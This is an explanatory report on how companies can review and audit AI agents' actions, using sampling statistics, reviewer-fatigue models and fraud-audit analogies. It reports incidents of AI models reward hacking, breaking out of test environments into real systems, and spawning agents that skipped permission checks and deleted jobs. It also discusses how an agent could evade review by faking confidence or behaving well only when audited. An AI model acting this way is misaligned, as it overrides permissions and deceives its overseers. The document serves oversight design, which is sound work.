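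*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up study of 10,104 comments from the same reviews, casts some doubt on the idea of careless reviewing. It confirmed the rise in approvals but called it small. The comments stayed about as long, with a mean of 17.6 words in the earliest tenth and 17.5 in the latest, and were just as varied in vocabulary and just as likely to refer to particular pieces of code or ask for a specific change. Experienced reviewers therefore wrote fewer comments, but no less detailed ones. Approval rates also tended to change before the comments became more or less technical, so a company that watched the wording for early signs of habituation would probably notice too late.

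### What would separate habituation from trust

Neither study measured the quality of the code. Yu, Liu and Zhang consider the rate of defects found after merging the cleanest test, but that rate could fall even as reviewers become habituated. Suppose that 200 of an agent's first 1,000 pull requests are faulty, and reviewers catch 120 and miss 80. The agent then improves, and only 100 of the next 1,000 are faulty. If reviewers now catch 40, they miss only 60. The code that reaches users has improved, even though the detection rate has dropped from 60% to 40%.

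To tell habituation from justified trust, a company needs to know how many faults reviewers catch and how many they miss. It could also give the same pull requests to people with different amounts of experience reviewing agents' work, or plant errors at a steady rate. Measuring active review time would help too. If it stays level while approvals rise, reviewers are probably still reading. If it falls while the detection rate holds steady, they have become more efficient.

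Trust that was once justified can also become dangerous if the agent changes or moves to unfamiliar work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of agents erodes the skills that oversight requires. Reviewers who had lost those skills would miss faults even when they read carefully.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

If each request leaves a reviewer less attentive to the next, asking less often could make an agent safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, by the independent researcher Emre Turan, explores this with a simulation. A guard scores each proposed action for risk and refers those above a threshold to a person. The share it refers is the escalation rate. The reviewer's reliability, r, is the chance of catching a dangerous action, and it depends on how many actions, ℓ, they have reviewed so far:

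r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer catches everything in the first C reviews, where C is the reviewer's capacity. Each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points, down to a floor, r_min, of 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 98% at the 26th review, 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this curve to 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which called for human approval or outright blocking. A dangerous action gets through if the guard fails to refer it or the tired reviewer approves it. For each capacity, Turan looked for the escalation rate that let through the fewest:

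| Reviewer capacity (C) | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if the guard refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Referring everything is never the safest choice in the simulation, because reviewing harmless requests leaves less attention for later dangerous ones. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer's average reliability is 64% over 80 reviews but 48% over 125. If the guard refers 80 actions, including 70 of the 83 dangerous ones spread evenly through the sequence, the reviewer catches about 45 of them. If the guard refers all 125 actions, the reviewer sees all 83 dangerous ones but catches only about 40.

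This works only if the guard can identify the riskier actions. If it chose 80 actions at random, they would include about 53 dangerous ones, and the reviewer would catch about 34. Referring every action would then be safer, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. The claim that more oversight can make an agent less safe therefore depends on a plausible assumption, and the percentages in the table are not estimates for real reviewers. The curve starts with a fresh reviewer who catches everything, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions. It also doesn't include recovery after a break, although breaks helped in Mackworth's experiments. Turan proposes measuring the real curve in a study of human reviewers. A company would need that measurement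 before using the model to choose an escalation rate.

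## How many actions to sample

A company whose agents take more actions than its staff can read may still want to know how often those actions are wrong. Financial auditors have the same problem with invoices and payments. They examine a sample and draw conclusions about the rest, following published standards for choosing the sample and judging the result.

### How auditors draw a sample

*AS 2315* is the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. The international equivalent is ISA 530, which Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, publishes as *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022). The international standard-setter, the IAASB (2026), proposed revising three related standards in August, partly because of new technology, but ISA 530 is not one of them.

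An auditor first defines the population, the full set of items the conclusion will cover. For AI agents, this might be every action that one version of an agent took in a day. The list of these items has to be complete. Checking recorded sales won't reveal unrecorded ones, so the PCAOB suggests starting from shipping documents and looking for the matching sales. A company could test an agent's log the same way, by picking emails from the mail server and checking that each one appears in the log.

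The auditor then defines a deviation, a failure to follow a prescribed control, such as a payment made without the required approval. The PCAOB notes that such a payment may still be proper, so errors in the accounts are normally less common than deviations. A company auditing agents must decide whether to count broken rules or harmful actions, because the two rates could differ widely.

The auditor next sets the tolerable rate, the highest deviation rate at which they would still rely on the control. The PCAOB considers 5% or less reasonable when the auditor relies heavily on the control and on the sample, and 10% or more when there is other evidence. The rate should probably be much lower for an agent that can delete customer data. The auditor also chooses a confidence level, and some auditors accept a 5 to 10% risk of trusting a control that they should not.

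Every item must have a chance of being selected. Auditors can use random numbers, or take every 50th item from a random starting point. ISA 530 advises against taking a block of consecutive items, because neighbouring items tend to resemble each other. If the paperwork for a selected item is missing and no other check is possible, the auditor counts the item as a deviation. The same rule would suit AI agents, since otherwise gaps in the log would make an agent look more reliable.

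Finally, the auditor projects the result onto the population. The deviation rate in the sample is the best estimate of the overall rate. Sums of money are scaled up, so if a sample of 50 items out of 1,000 contains $3,000 of overstatements, the projected total is $60,000. The auditor must also allow for the chance that the sample doesn't represent the population. With a tolerable rate of 5%, the PCAOB considers a sample of 60 items with no deviations good enough, but two or more deviations may be too many.

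### The size of a clean sample

The figure of 60 follows from a short calculation. If a share p of all actions is faulty, an action drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − p, and n such actions are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A company that wants this probability to be no more than 5% sets it equal to 0.05 and solves for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a fault rate of 1%, ln(0.05) is −2.996 and ln(0.99) is −0.01005. Dividing the first by the second gives 298.1, which rounds up to 299 actions. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05.

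| Fault rate to rule out | Clean sample needed, 95% confidence | Clean sample needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

A 95% confidence level means that if a company's agents had a fault rate of 1% or more, the company would find at least one fault in at least 95% of such samples. This differs from a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, which would also depend on what the company knew beforehand.

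Researchers have begun to apply the formula to AI. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, requires 90 independent runs without the outcome in question to rule out a 5% rate at 99% confidence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that 17 audits per quarter would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if 25% of all audits would fail; a lower failure rate would require more audits.

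The sample size can also be estimated without a calculator. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is about 3/p. Equivalently, if n sampled actions are all clean, the upper limit on the fault rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting operations without complications, and advises using it for more than 30 cases. Drug companies apply it to side effects that never appeared in their trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate of the fault rate, so 50 clean actions are consistent with any rate from zero to about 6%.

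If one of the 299 sampled actions is faulty, the best estimate of the fault rate is 0.33%, but the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%, so the sample no longer rules out a rate of 1%. To allow for one fault and still rule out that rate, a company needs to sample 473 actions. The larger sample is often worthwhile, because even an agent with a true fault rate of 0.1% will have at least one fault in a sample of 299 about 26% of the time. Under ISA 530, auditors should likewise take larger samples when they expect more deviations.

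### Why the number of actions hardly matters

The formula does not contain N, the total number of actions. If 1% of actions are faulty, each sampled action has a 1% chance of being faulty, whether the agents took ten thousand actions or a million.

Strictly, this holds only if the company can draw the same action twice. When it sets each reviewed action aside, every sound one it removes slightly raises the share of faults among the rest, so it needs a somewhat smaller sample. The exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* applies to shipments of animals that may carry an infection. The correction matters only for small populations:

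| Actions in the population | Clean sample that rules out a 1% fault rate | Sampling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 258 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 294 | 2.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 299 | 0.03% |

Under the PCAOB's auditing standard, the number of items in a population has virtually no effect on sample size unless the population is very small. The auditing standard ISA 530 describes the effect as negligible.

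The company in the earlier example has 10,000 agent actions and 40 hours of review a day, so its reviewers could spend eight minutes on each of 299 randomly chosen actions. If the agents' output grew to a million actions a day, the same reviewers could still do that. Attention per action would fall from 14.4 seconds to 0.144 seconds and the sampling rate from 3% to 0.03%, but the company would know its fault rate about as precisely as before.

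A company that reviews only a tiny share of its agents' actions may still know how they behave. Even if less than 0.01% of agent activity at frontier AI companies reaches dedicated human safety review, that could be plenty for estimating a fault rate, provided the total is large and the reviewers choose actions at random. For example, 0.01% of ten million actions is 1,000.

### What a clean sample leaves open

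Estimating how many faults there are is much easier than finding them. A sample of 299 actions with no faults is consistent with a fault rate of up to about 1%, which means up to about 100 faults among 10,000 actions, or 10,000 among a million. If the rate were 1%, reviewers who recognised every fault in a sample of that size would find about three on average, whichever the total. They could correct those three, but the faults outside the sample would remain.

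Sampling is even less likely to catch a single disastrous action, such as deleting a customer database. A sample of 299 has a 3% chance of including that action if the agents took 10,000 actions, and a 0.03% chance if they took a million. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the company would have to review 95% of its agents' actions. Veterinary scientists have the same difficulty in showing that a herd is free of disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that certainty would require a perfect test on every animal.

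Even measuring the rate of rare faults takes a large sample. To show that fewer than one action in 10,000 has a serious fault, the company would need to review about 30,000 actions, or everything its agents do in three days, and find no serious faults.

Auditors deal with such cases by checking some items individually instead of sampling them. Under *AS 2315*, they examine every item for which they cannot justify any sampling risk, such as a transaction large enough to distort the accounts on its own. For an agent, the obvious items to check this way are irreversible actions with serious consequences. Unlike the random sample, this work grows with the number of actions. At ten minutes each, the 80 irreversible actions a day in the example take a third of the 40 hours, but a million actions a day would include 8,000 irreversible ones, which would take 1,333 hours.

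### When reviewers miss faults

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. Auditors call the chance of an unrepresentative sample "sampling risk". "Nonsampling risk" covers other causes of a wrong conclusion, including when an auditor looks at an error but fails to notice it. The PCAOB warns that an auditor can check every transaction and still miss a material error.

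A fault comes to light only if reviewers draw the action and then recognise the problem. With a detection rate d, each draw reveals a fault with probability p × d, and the formula becomes

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p × d)

Testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers detect faults at that rate, ruling out a 1% fault rate takes about 2,200 actions instead of 299. A company that reviewed 299, found nothing and did not correct for its reviewers' mistakes would believe the fault rate was below 1% when it could be as high as 7.3%. An auditor with time to investigate should do better than a tester clicking through prompts, but few companies know how much better.

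The earlier model of review time, with 10 seconds of reading in and a τ of 60 seconds, gives these figures for ruling out a 1% fault rate:

| Time per action | Detection rate | Clean sample needed | Total review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 seconds | 7% | 4,236 | 16.9 hours |
| 42 seconds | 41% | 724 | 8.4 hours |
| 144 seconds | 89% | 335 | 13.4 hours |
| 8 minutes | Almost 100% | 299 | 40 hours |

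Reviewing each action for 42 seconds again takes the least total time. Total time is roughly proportional to t/d(t), so the review time at which reviewers catch the most faults per hour also lets them measure the fault rate in the fewest hours.

Longer reviews are safer, though, when the company is unsure of its detection rate. Suppose τ is really 120 seconds. The detection rate at 42 seconds is then 23% instead of 41%, and a clean sample of 724 rules out only fault rates above 1.8%. At 144 seconds the detection rate falls proportionally less, from 89% to 67%, and a clean sample of 335 rules out rates above 1.3%. Increasing the sample size does not help detect faults that reviewers could never recognise.

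### Random, stratified and risk-based selection

A simple random sample gives every action the same chance of selection. Reviewers can draw one without knowing where the faults are likely to be, and its fault rate directly estimates the rate among all actions. But reviewers spend most of their time on harmless actions.

Auditors often use stratified sampling, in which they divide the population into groups of similar items and sample each group separately. They may group items by value or, for unpaid bills, by age. This lets them concentrate on the largest or riskiest items, and it can reduce the total sample size because items within a group vary less. In ISA 530's example, 20% of the items make up 90% of an account's value. An auditor can sample from those items to reach a conclusion about the 90%, but needs other evidence about the remaining 10% unless it is too small to matter.

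Another method samples individual units of money and examines the items that contain them, so a $10,000 invoice is 100 times as likely to be selected as a $100 one. A company could similarly sample agent actions in proportion to a risk score. To estimate the overall fault rate, it would then have to give less weight to faults in actions it was more likely to select.

Risk-based selection sends reviewers to the actions that seem most likely to be faulty. It can catch far more faults than random selection, but the reviewed actions don't represent the whole. In the earlier hypothetical example, a model picks out 20% of the company's 10,000 actions, and these contain 69% of the faults. If 100 of the 10,000 actions are faulty, the fault rate is 3.5% in the risky group and 0.4% in the rest. A company that reviewed only the risky group and applied its rate to all actions would estimate 345 faults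 instead of the actual 100. If it ignored the rest, it would not notice if the 31 faults there rose to 310.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* gives auditors wide discretion to pick work that is important, new or apparently unreviewed. It still recommends choosing some audits at random or by stratified sampling, so that the results show trends.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically what random checks contribute. In its method, an AI system makes a series of decisions, each with a confidence score. People audit every decision that scores below a threshold and spot-check the others with a small probability, γ (gamma). The aim is to audit as little as possible while keeping the share of errors that escape audit close to a target, α (alpha).

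The threshold moves whenever an audit finds an error. An error in a low-confidence decision lowers it slightly, because the method is sending errors to the auditor as intended. An error found in a spot check of a high-confidence decision raises it sharply, because there are others like it that nobody checked. With α at 10% and γ at 5%, the rise is 170 times as large as the fall. If γ were zero, the auditor would never learn of errors in high-confidence decisions, and the threshold could only go down.

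After an expected total of E errors, the share that escaped audit differs from the target by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / E

where η (eta) controls how far the threshold moves each time. This holds however the errors arise and however poor the confidence scores are, although poor scores mean more auditing. It is a weak guarantee when errors are rare. With spot checks on 1% of high-confidence decisions, 1/γ alone is 100, so after 1,000 errors the gap could still be more than ten percentage points. Spot checks on 10% would reduce that part of the gap to one point. The proof also assumes an auditor who never misses an error.

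The company in the example could combine the three approaches within its 40 hours:

| Actions reviewed each day | Number | Time on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All irreversible actions | 80 | 10 minutes | 13.3 hours |
| Random sample of the others | 335 | 144 seconds | 13.4 hours |
| Others with the highest risk scores | About 1,140 | 42 seconds | 13.3 hours |

Only the random sample can be used to estimate the fault rate among reversible actions. Reviewers spend the rest of their time catching faults, and a company already confident of its fault rate could move more hours from the random sample to that work.

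### Review needed to reach a set reliability

A company may want to know what share of an agent's work people must check and correct to make the results good enough, rather than the agent's fault rate. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to work this out, called Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY). Chatrath and most of the other researchers work at Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI systems.

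One study tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system searched the record, gave one of four verdicts and stated its confidence. Under the review policy, verdicts below a confidence threshold go to a clinician, and the rest are accepted without review.

For each system, Chatrath and colleagues used half the cases to find the threshold that required the least review while meeting a target of 76% correct verdicts plus a margin of five percentage points. They then tested that threshold unchanged on the other half. A system passed if the lower limit of its reliability, at 95% confidence, was at least 76%.

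If clinicians review a share e of the cases, overall reliability is

R = (1 − e) × (accuracy of unreviewed verdicts) + e × (accuracy of clinicians)

No clinician actually reviewed the cases for this test. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would be right 90% of the time. Results for seven of the systems show how loosely the amount of review follows accuracy:

| System | Accuracy without review | Share reviewed | Estimated reliability with review | Passed |
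|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | No |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | Yes |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | Only with full review |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 80.9% | Yes |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 87.4% | Yes |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were similarly accurate, but Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence was a better guide to which verdicts were wrong. The formula implies that about 84% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed verdicts were correct, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. If clinicians had picked Sonnet 5's cases at random, they would have had to review roughly 75% of them to reach the same reliability.

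The shares are approximate, partly because a system that states only a few levels of confidence offers only a few possible thresholds. Gemini-3.1-Pro used five levels, and no threshold short of full review met the target on the first half of the cases. Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its own verdicts better than MiniMax-M3 did, but its nearest usable threshold sent far more cases to review than the target required. GLM-5.2 seemed to need the least review, but its estimate was barely above the target, with a lower limit of 72.5%.

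Whether a system passes also depends heavily on how often the clinicians are right. Sonnet 5 would pass if they were right at least 67.7% of the time, while GPT-5.4 would need them to be right at least 80.5% of the time. If they are right 90% of the time, as assumed, no amount of review could raise any system's reliability above 90%. That assumption may be too high, since the cases that go to clinicians are likely to be harder than average.

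READY reports its results as shares of the work, so review hours grow with output. Reviewing 29.6% of cases means 2,960 reviews for 10,000 cases and 296,000 for a million. The policy also leaves high-confidence verdicts unchecked, so a company using it would need a separate random sample of those verdicts to find out whether they were still 84% correct a few months later.

### Where agents break the assumptions

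Faults in agents' work tend to cluster because one mistaken belief can spoil many later steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* used an AI model to trace the causes of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original fault typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure came much later.

Clustering does not bias a random sample of single actions. If 100 of 10,000 actions are faulty, each draw has a 1% chance of finding one, even if all 100 belong to two sessions. But clustering matters a great deal when reviewers draw whole sessions to save reading-in time. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes the standard correction for animals that live in herds, known as the design effect:

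D = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

Here b is the number of items drawn from each group, and ρ (rho) measures how alike items in the same group are, from 0 (no more alike than any other items) to 1 (identical). Suppose reviewers read five sessions of 60 actions each and ρ is 0.5. Then D is 30.5, so the 300 actions provide about as much information as ten independent ones. If all 300 are sound, the company can rule out only fault rates above about 26%.

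When reviewers see only single actions, a late step may look reasonable because they haven't seen the early mistake behind it. In 72% of the 95 failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but a reviewer would have had to read the right part to see it. One solution is to draw actions at random and let reviewers read back through the session as far as they need to. This keeps the sample random but takes longer per action.

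Agents' behaviour also varies by chance, so an agent can do a task safely once and cause damage the next time. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), an agent given the same change-request task 32 times caused damage in four of the runs. At that rate, eight test runs in a row would all be clean about a third of the time. On each of several other tasks, the agent had eight clean runs out of eight, which still leaves room for a damage rate of up to 36.9%. A sample of past actions predicts future behaviour only if the tasks and the agent stay much the same.

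An agent might behave differently when it expects a review. ISA 530 warns auditors against predictable choices, such as always avoiding the first entry on a page, and notes that deviations may be deliberate. If a company always reviews deployments and never reviews file edits, an agent that worked this out might behave well only during deployments. An agent that sets its own confidence score could also avoid review by claiming to be certain. Random spot checks are harder to evade, especially if the company selects actions to check only after the agent has taken them. The guarantee Gibbs and colleagues prove holds even if errors depend on earlier audits, as long as nobody can predict the next spot check.

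A new model version may make different mistakes from the old one. Chatrath and colleagues tie each READY result to one version of the agent, its tools and its instructions, and run the tests again after any material change. The same caution applies to an audit sample. If 150 of the 299 clean actions came from the old version and 149 from the new one, the company can rule out only fault rates above about 2% for the new version.

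## How often to audit

A clean audit sample shows that an agent behaved well up to the day of the audit. A fault that starts the next day can continue until the next audit, however large the sample was. A company therefore has to choose an audit interval (the time between checks of an agent's past actions) as well as a sample size.

The interval between audits affects exposure, the number of actions that agents take between the start of a fault and its discovery. Exposure includes sound actions as well as faulty ones, so if a fault spoils one action in 100, an exposure of 7,000 actions includes about 70 faulty ones.

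### From interval to exposure

Suppose an update makes an agent copy some customers' details into the wrong file, and the fault persists until someone finds it. Auditors check the agent every T days. Let d now be the probability that one whole audit finds the fault, which depends on the sample size and on how well auditors recognise a faulty action.

If the fault starts at a random moment, the first audit comes T/2 later on average. Auditors need an average of 1/d audits to find the fault, so 1/d − 1 audits miss it, and each miss adds another T:

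expected delay = T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

The expected exposure is the average delay multiplied by the number of actions per day. With perfect weekly audits (d = 1) and 2,000 actions a day, the average delay is 3.5 days and the exposure is 7,000 actions. If each audit finds the fault half the time, the average delay is 10.5 days and the exposure is 21,000 actions, the same as with perfect audits every three weeks.

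| Actions per day | Audit interval | Exposure if d = 1 | Exposure if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 7 days | 7,000 | 21,000 |
| 20,000 | 7 days | 70,000 | 210,000 |
| 20,000 | 16.8 hours | 7,000 | 21,000 |

If volume grows tenfold, the company has to audit ten times as often to keep exposure the same. These exposure figures are also only averages. When d is 0.5, one fault in eight survives three weekly audits and so runs for at least two weeks.

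A company can audit more often without spending more hours if it makes each audit smaller. Suppose a fault affects 1% of actions, auditors always recognise it, and they sample from the latest day's work. A weekly sample of 299 actions has a 95% chance of finding the fault, and auditors find it after 3.9 days on average. Daily samples of 43 actions take about the same time per week. Each has a 35% chance of finding the fault, but auditors find it after 2.3 days on average. The advantage shrinks if auditors need a long time to prepare for each session.

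The formula assumes that every audit has the same independent chance of success. If d is 0.5 because auditors can recognise only half of all kinds of fault, more frequent audits will never find the rest.

Faults that come and go are another exception. *Detection and Detectability of Intermittent Faults* (2020), a mathematical study of control charts (which track measurements of a process for unusual changes), shows that the conditions for guaranteed detection are stricter for intermittent faults than for persistent ones. It suggests measuring more often, though this may cause more false alarms.

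### Intervals in actions and in days

A weekly audit comes every 14,000 actions at one company and every 140,000 at another. If d is 1, a company that audits every 14,000 actions keeps its average exposure at 7,000 actions, even when its agents speed up.

The number of days between audits still matters because some harm grows with time, such as the risk from a password that an agent has posted publicly. An agent that takes 20 actions a day would also take nearly two years to reach 14,000 actions. A sensible rule would be to audit every 14,000 actions or every seven days, whichever comes first.

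A lapse at Anthropic shows why both units are useful. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. These were exchanges with a model, not agent actions, but the calculation is the same. At roughly 400,000 exchanges a day, a weekly test that always detected missing filters would have limited the exposure to about 1.4 million exchanges on average.

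The audit would have had to test the filters themselves. The setting that turned them off also stopped the system from recording flagged exchanges, so auditors who read only flagged exchanges would have found nothing, however often they audited. Anthropic later searched the stored transcripts and found no evidence of worrying misuse, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's own document.

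### Reversible and irreversible actions

If a company can undo an action, it can still repair the harm after a later audit, though the repair usually takes more work as exposure grows. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was learning to win rewards without doing its tasks properly. One sign was that it wrote notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that did not mention one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company went back to a saved copy from before the problem and discarded three days of training. Anthropic would have lost less training if it had noticed the problem earlier, and it could not have gone back at all without a saved copy.

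For irreversible actions, an audit can only reveal the harm and prevent more of it. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, an exposure of 7,000 actions includes 56 irreversible ones. More frequent audits reduce that number, but preventing the first one requires a check before the action is taken.

A person or software can make that check. After its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

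Another option is to delay the point at which an action becomes permanent. An email system can hold an agent's messages for an hour, and a file system can keep deleted files for 30 days. People can then reverse the action, but only if auditors find the fault before the delay ends. With weekly audits and a d of 0.5, about 5% of faults would go unnoticed for more than 30 days, and the earliest deletions would be permanent.

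Audits and delays don't work on agents that leave no record. rud.is describes a case in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started others that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Monitoring covered none of these agents, so staff learned of them only from the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

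### How long fraud runs before discovery

Companies have more experience of slow discovery with fraud by their own staff. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that they investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud ran for 12 months before anyone detected it, and losses were higher in the longer cases:

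| Time before detection | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 33% | $40,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 |
| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 |
| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 |
| Over 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 |

Longer frauds cause larger losses probably partly because more of them are committed by people who can steal quickly. Frauds by owners and executives ran for a median of 23 months and cost $20,700 a month, while those by ordinary employees ran for eight months and cost $6,300 a month. Earlier discovery would still have helped, because 56% of organisations recovered none of the money and only 15% recovered all of it.

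The cases are also self-selected. Members chose whether to answer, and ACFE asked each for the largest case they had investigated in the period. Smaller frauds that ended quickly are probably under-represented, which makes the typical duration look too long. The data also leave out undetected frauds, as ACFE's *The Impact of Fraud at U.S. Public Companies Benchmarking Report* (2025) acknowledges, and this makes the typical duration look too short. The 12-month figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for all fraud. It is even less reliable as a forecast for AI agents, whose faults are often accidental and whose logs can be more complete than a company's paperwork.

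### Fixed, random and event-triggered audits

Evenly spaced audits work best for accidental faults. A fault is more likely to start in a long gap between audits than in a short one, so uneven gaps lengthen the average delay before an audit finds it. If audits find every fault, the expected delay is 3.5 days when they are exactly a week apart and seven days when they happen at completely random times, once a week on average. Choosing one random moment in each calendar week gives an expected delay of 4.1 days, though two audits may be almost two weeks apart.

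*The Critical Horizon* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a different problem, tracing a failure in a long process back to the step that caused it. When every step obscures the evidence equally, the worst-case difficulty depends on the largest number of steps between inspections, so even spacing is best. When some steps obscure more evidence, inspections should be closer together around them.

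Random timing has an advantage when someone could plan around a fixed schedule. A cashier who knows that the auditor counts the cash on Fridays can borrow from the till on Monday and return the money on Thursday. In ACFE's data, the median duration of a fraud was eight months and the median loss was $74,000 at organisations with surprise audits, compared with 16 months and $149,000 at those without.

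Surprise audits may not be the only reason that organisations using them found fraud sooner. Among organisations with at least 100 employees, 52% used surprise audits, compared with 16% of smaller ones, which also lacked many other controls. Organisations with a code of conduct also found fraud sooner, after 12 months instead of 18, although a code does not involve looking for fraud. Better management probably explains part of the faster detection in both cases.

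An agent could exploit a fixed audit schedule only if auditors looked just at its behaviour on audit days. If they sample from a complete log that the agent cannot alter, good behaviour on those days does not hide what it did on other days. A company could combine regular audits of the log, which limit the time between audits, with occasional unannounced checks of live work.

Event-triggered audits start when something suggests a fault, such as a complaint, a sudden rise in deletions or an incident at another company. They matter because problems are often found outside scheduled checks. Tips led to the discovery of 43% of the frauds in ACFE's survey, while internal audit found 15%.

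An outside event also led Anthropic to discover its models' unauthorised access. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, and two days later Anthropic began reviewing its own test transcripts. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, and Willison notes in *30th July 2026* (2026) that the earliest dated from April. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

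Frequent small samples would probably not have caught them either. A random sample of 299 of these runs would have had a 1.3% chance of including one of the six. If runs like those six kept occurring at the same rate, weekly samples of that size would find one after about a year and a half on average. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

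Searching every transcript creates more work because the flagged ones need review. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a sweep that flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. At one minute each, reviewing them by hand would take about 153,000 hours, or more than 75 years of full-time work for one person. Anthropic used its own models to help with the analysis.

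### Continuous auditing

In finance, continuous auditing means that software checks transactions soon after they happen, instead of waiting for a scheduled audit. Suppose software checks a share s of an agent's actions, a fault affects a share p of them, and the software recognises a share r of the faulty actions it checks. If each action is an independent chance to find the fault, then on average

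exposure = 1 / (s × p × r)

If the fault affects 1% of actions and the software recognises half of the faulty ones, checking every action gives an exposure of 200 actions at any volume. The software would find the fault after about 2.4 hours at 2,000 actions a day and after about 14 minutes at 20,000.

Exposure depends heavily on the share of actions checked. According to rud.is, Anthropic's automated monitors check 25% of the more consequential tool calls by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic in which models use tools. In the example, those rates would give exposures of 800 and 100,000 actions.

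Evidence from fraud is encouraging but hard to interpret. In ACFE's survey, frauds ran for nine months at organisations that actively monitored their data and 16 months at those that did not. About half of the organisations had such monitoring, yet no more than 5% of the frauds were first detected by automated monitoring. Monitoring may have deterred some people or helped auditors in other ways, but the organisations that used it may also have had better controls overall.

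A flag also has to reach someone who can act on it. If the agent keeps working while a flag waits two days for review, it takes another 4,000 actions at 2,000 a day, or 40,000 at 20,000 a day. According to rud.is, a second round of automated filtering at Anthropic leaves about 50 agent runs a week for people to review. That figure measures the reviewers' workload, not how long each run waits. To know its exposure, a company needs to record the time from each flag to a decision and how many actions the agent takes in between.

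A reviewer's decision can be wrong as well as late. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which left those tasks in use for longer. Pausing the agent when software flags a problem stops exposure from growing while it waits for review, but the fault continues if the reviewer wrongly lets the agent resume.

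## How attention per action falls as output grows

If agents' output grows faster than reviewers' hours, attention per action falls even if every reviewer works as carefully as before. Suppose the company in the running example, which has 10,000 agent actions and 40 hours of review a day, increases its actions 4.6-fold and its review hours by 20% every year. Attention per action then falls each year to 1.2/4.6, or about 26%, of its previous level, going from 14.4 seconds to 3.8 after one year and 1.0 after two.

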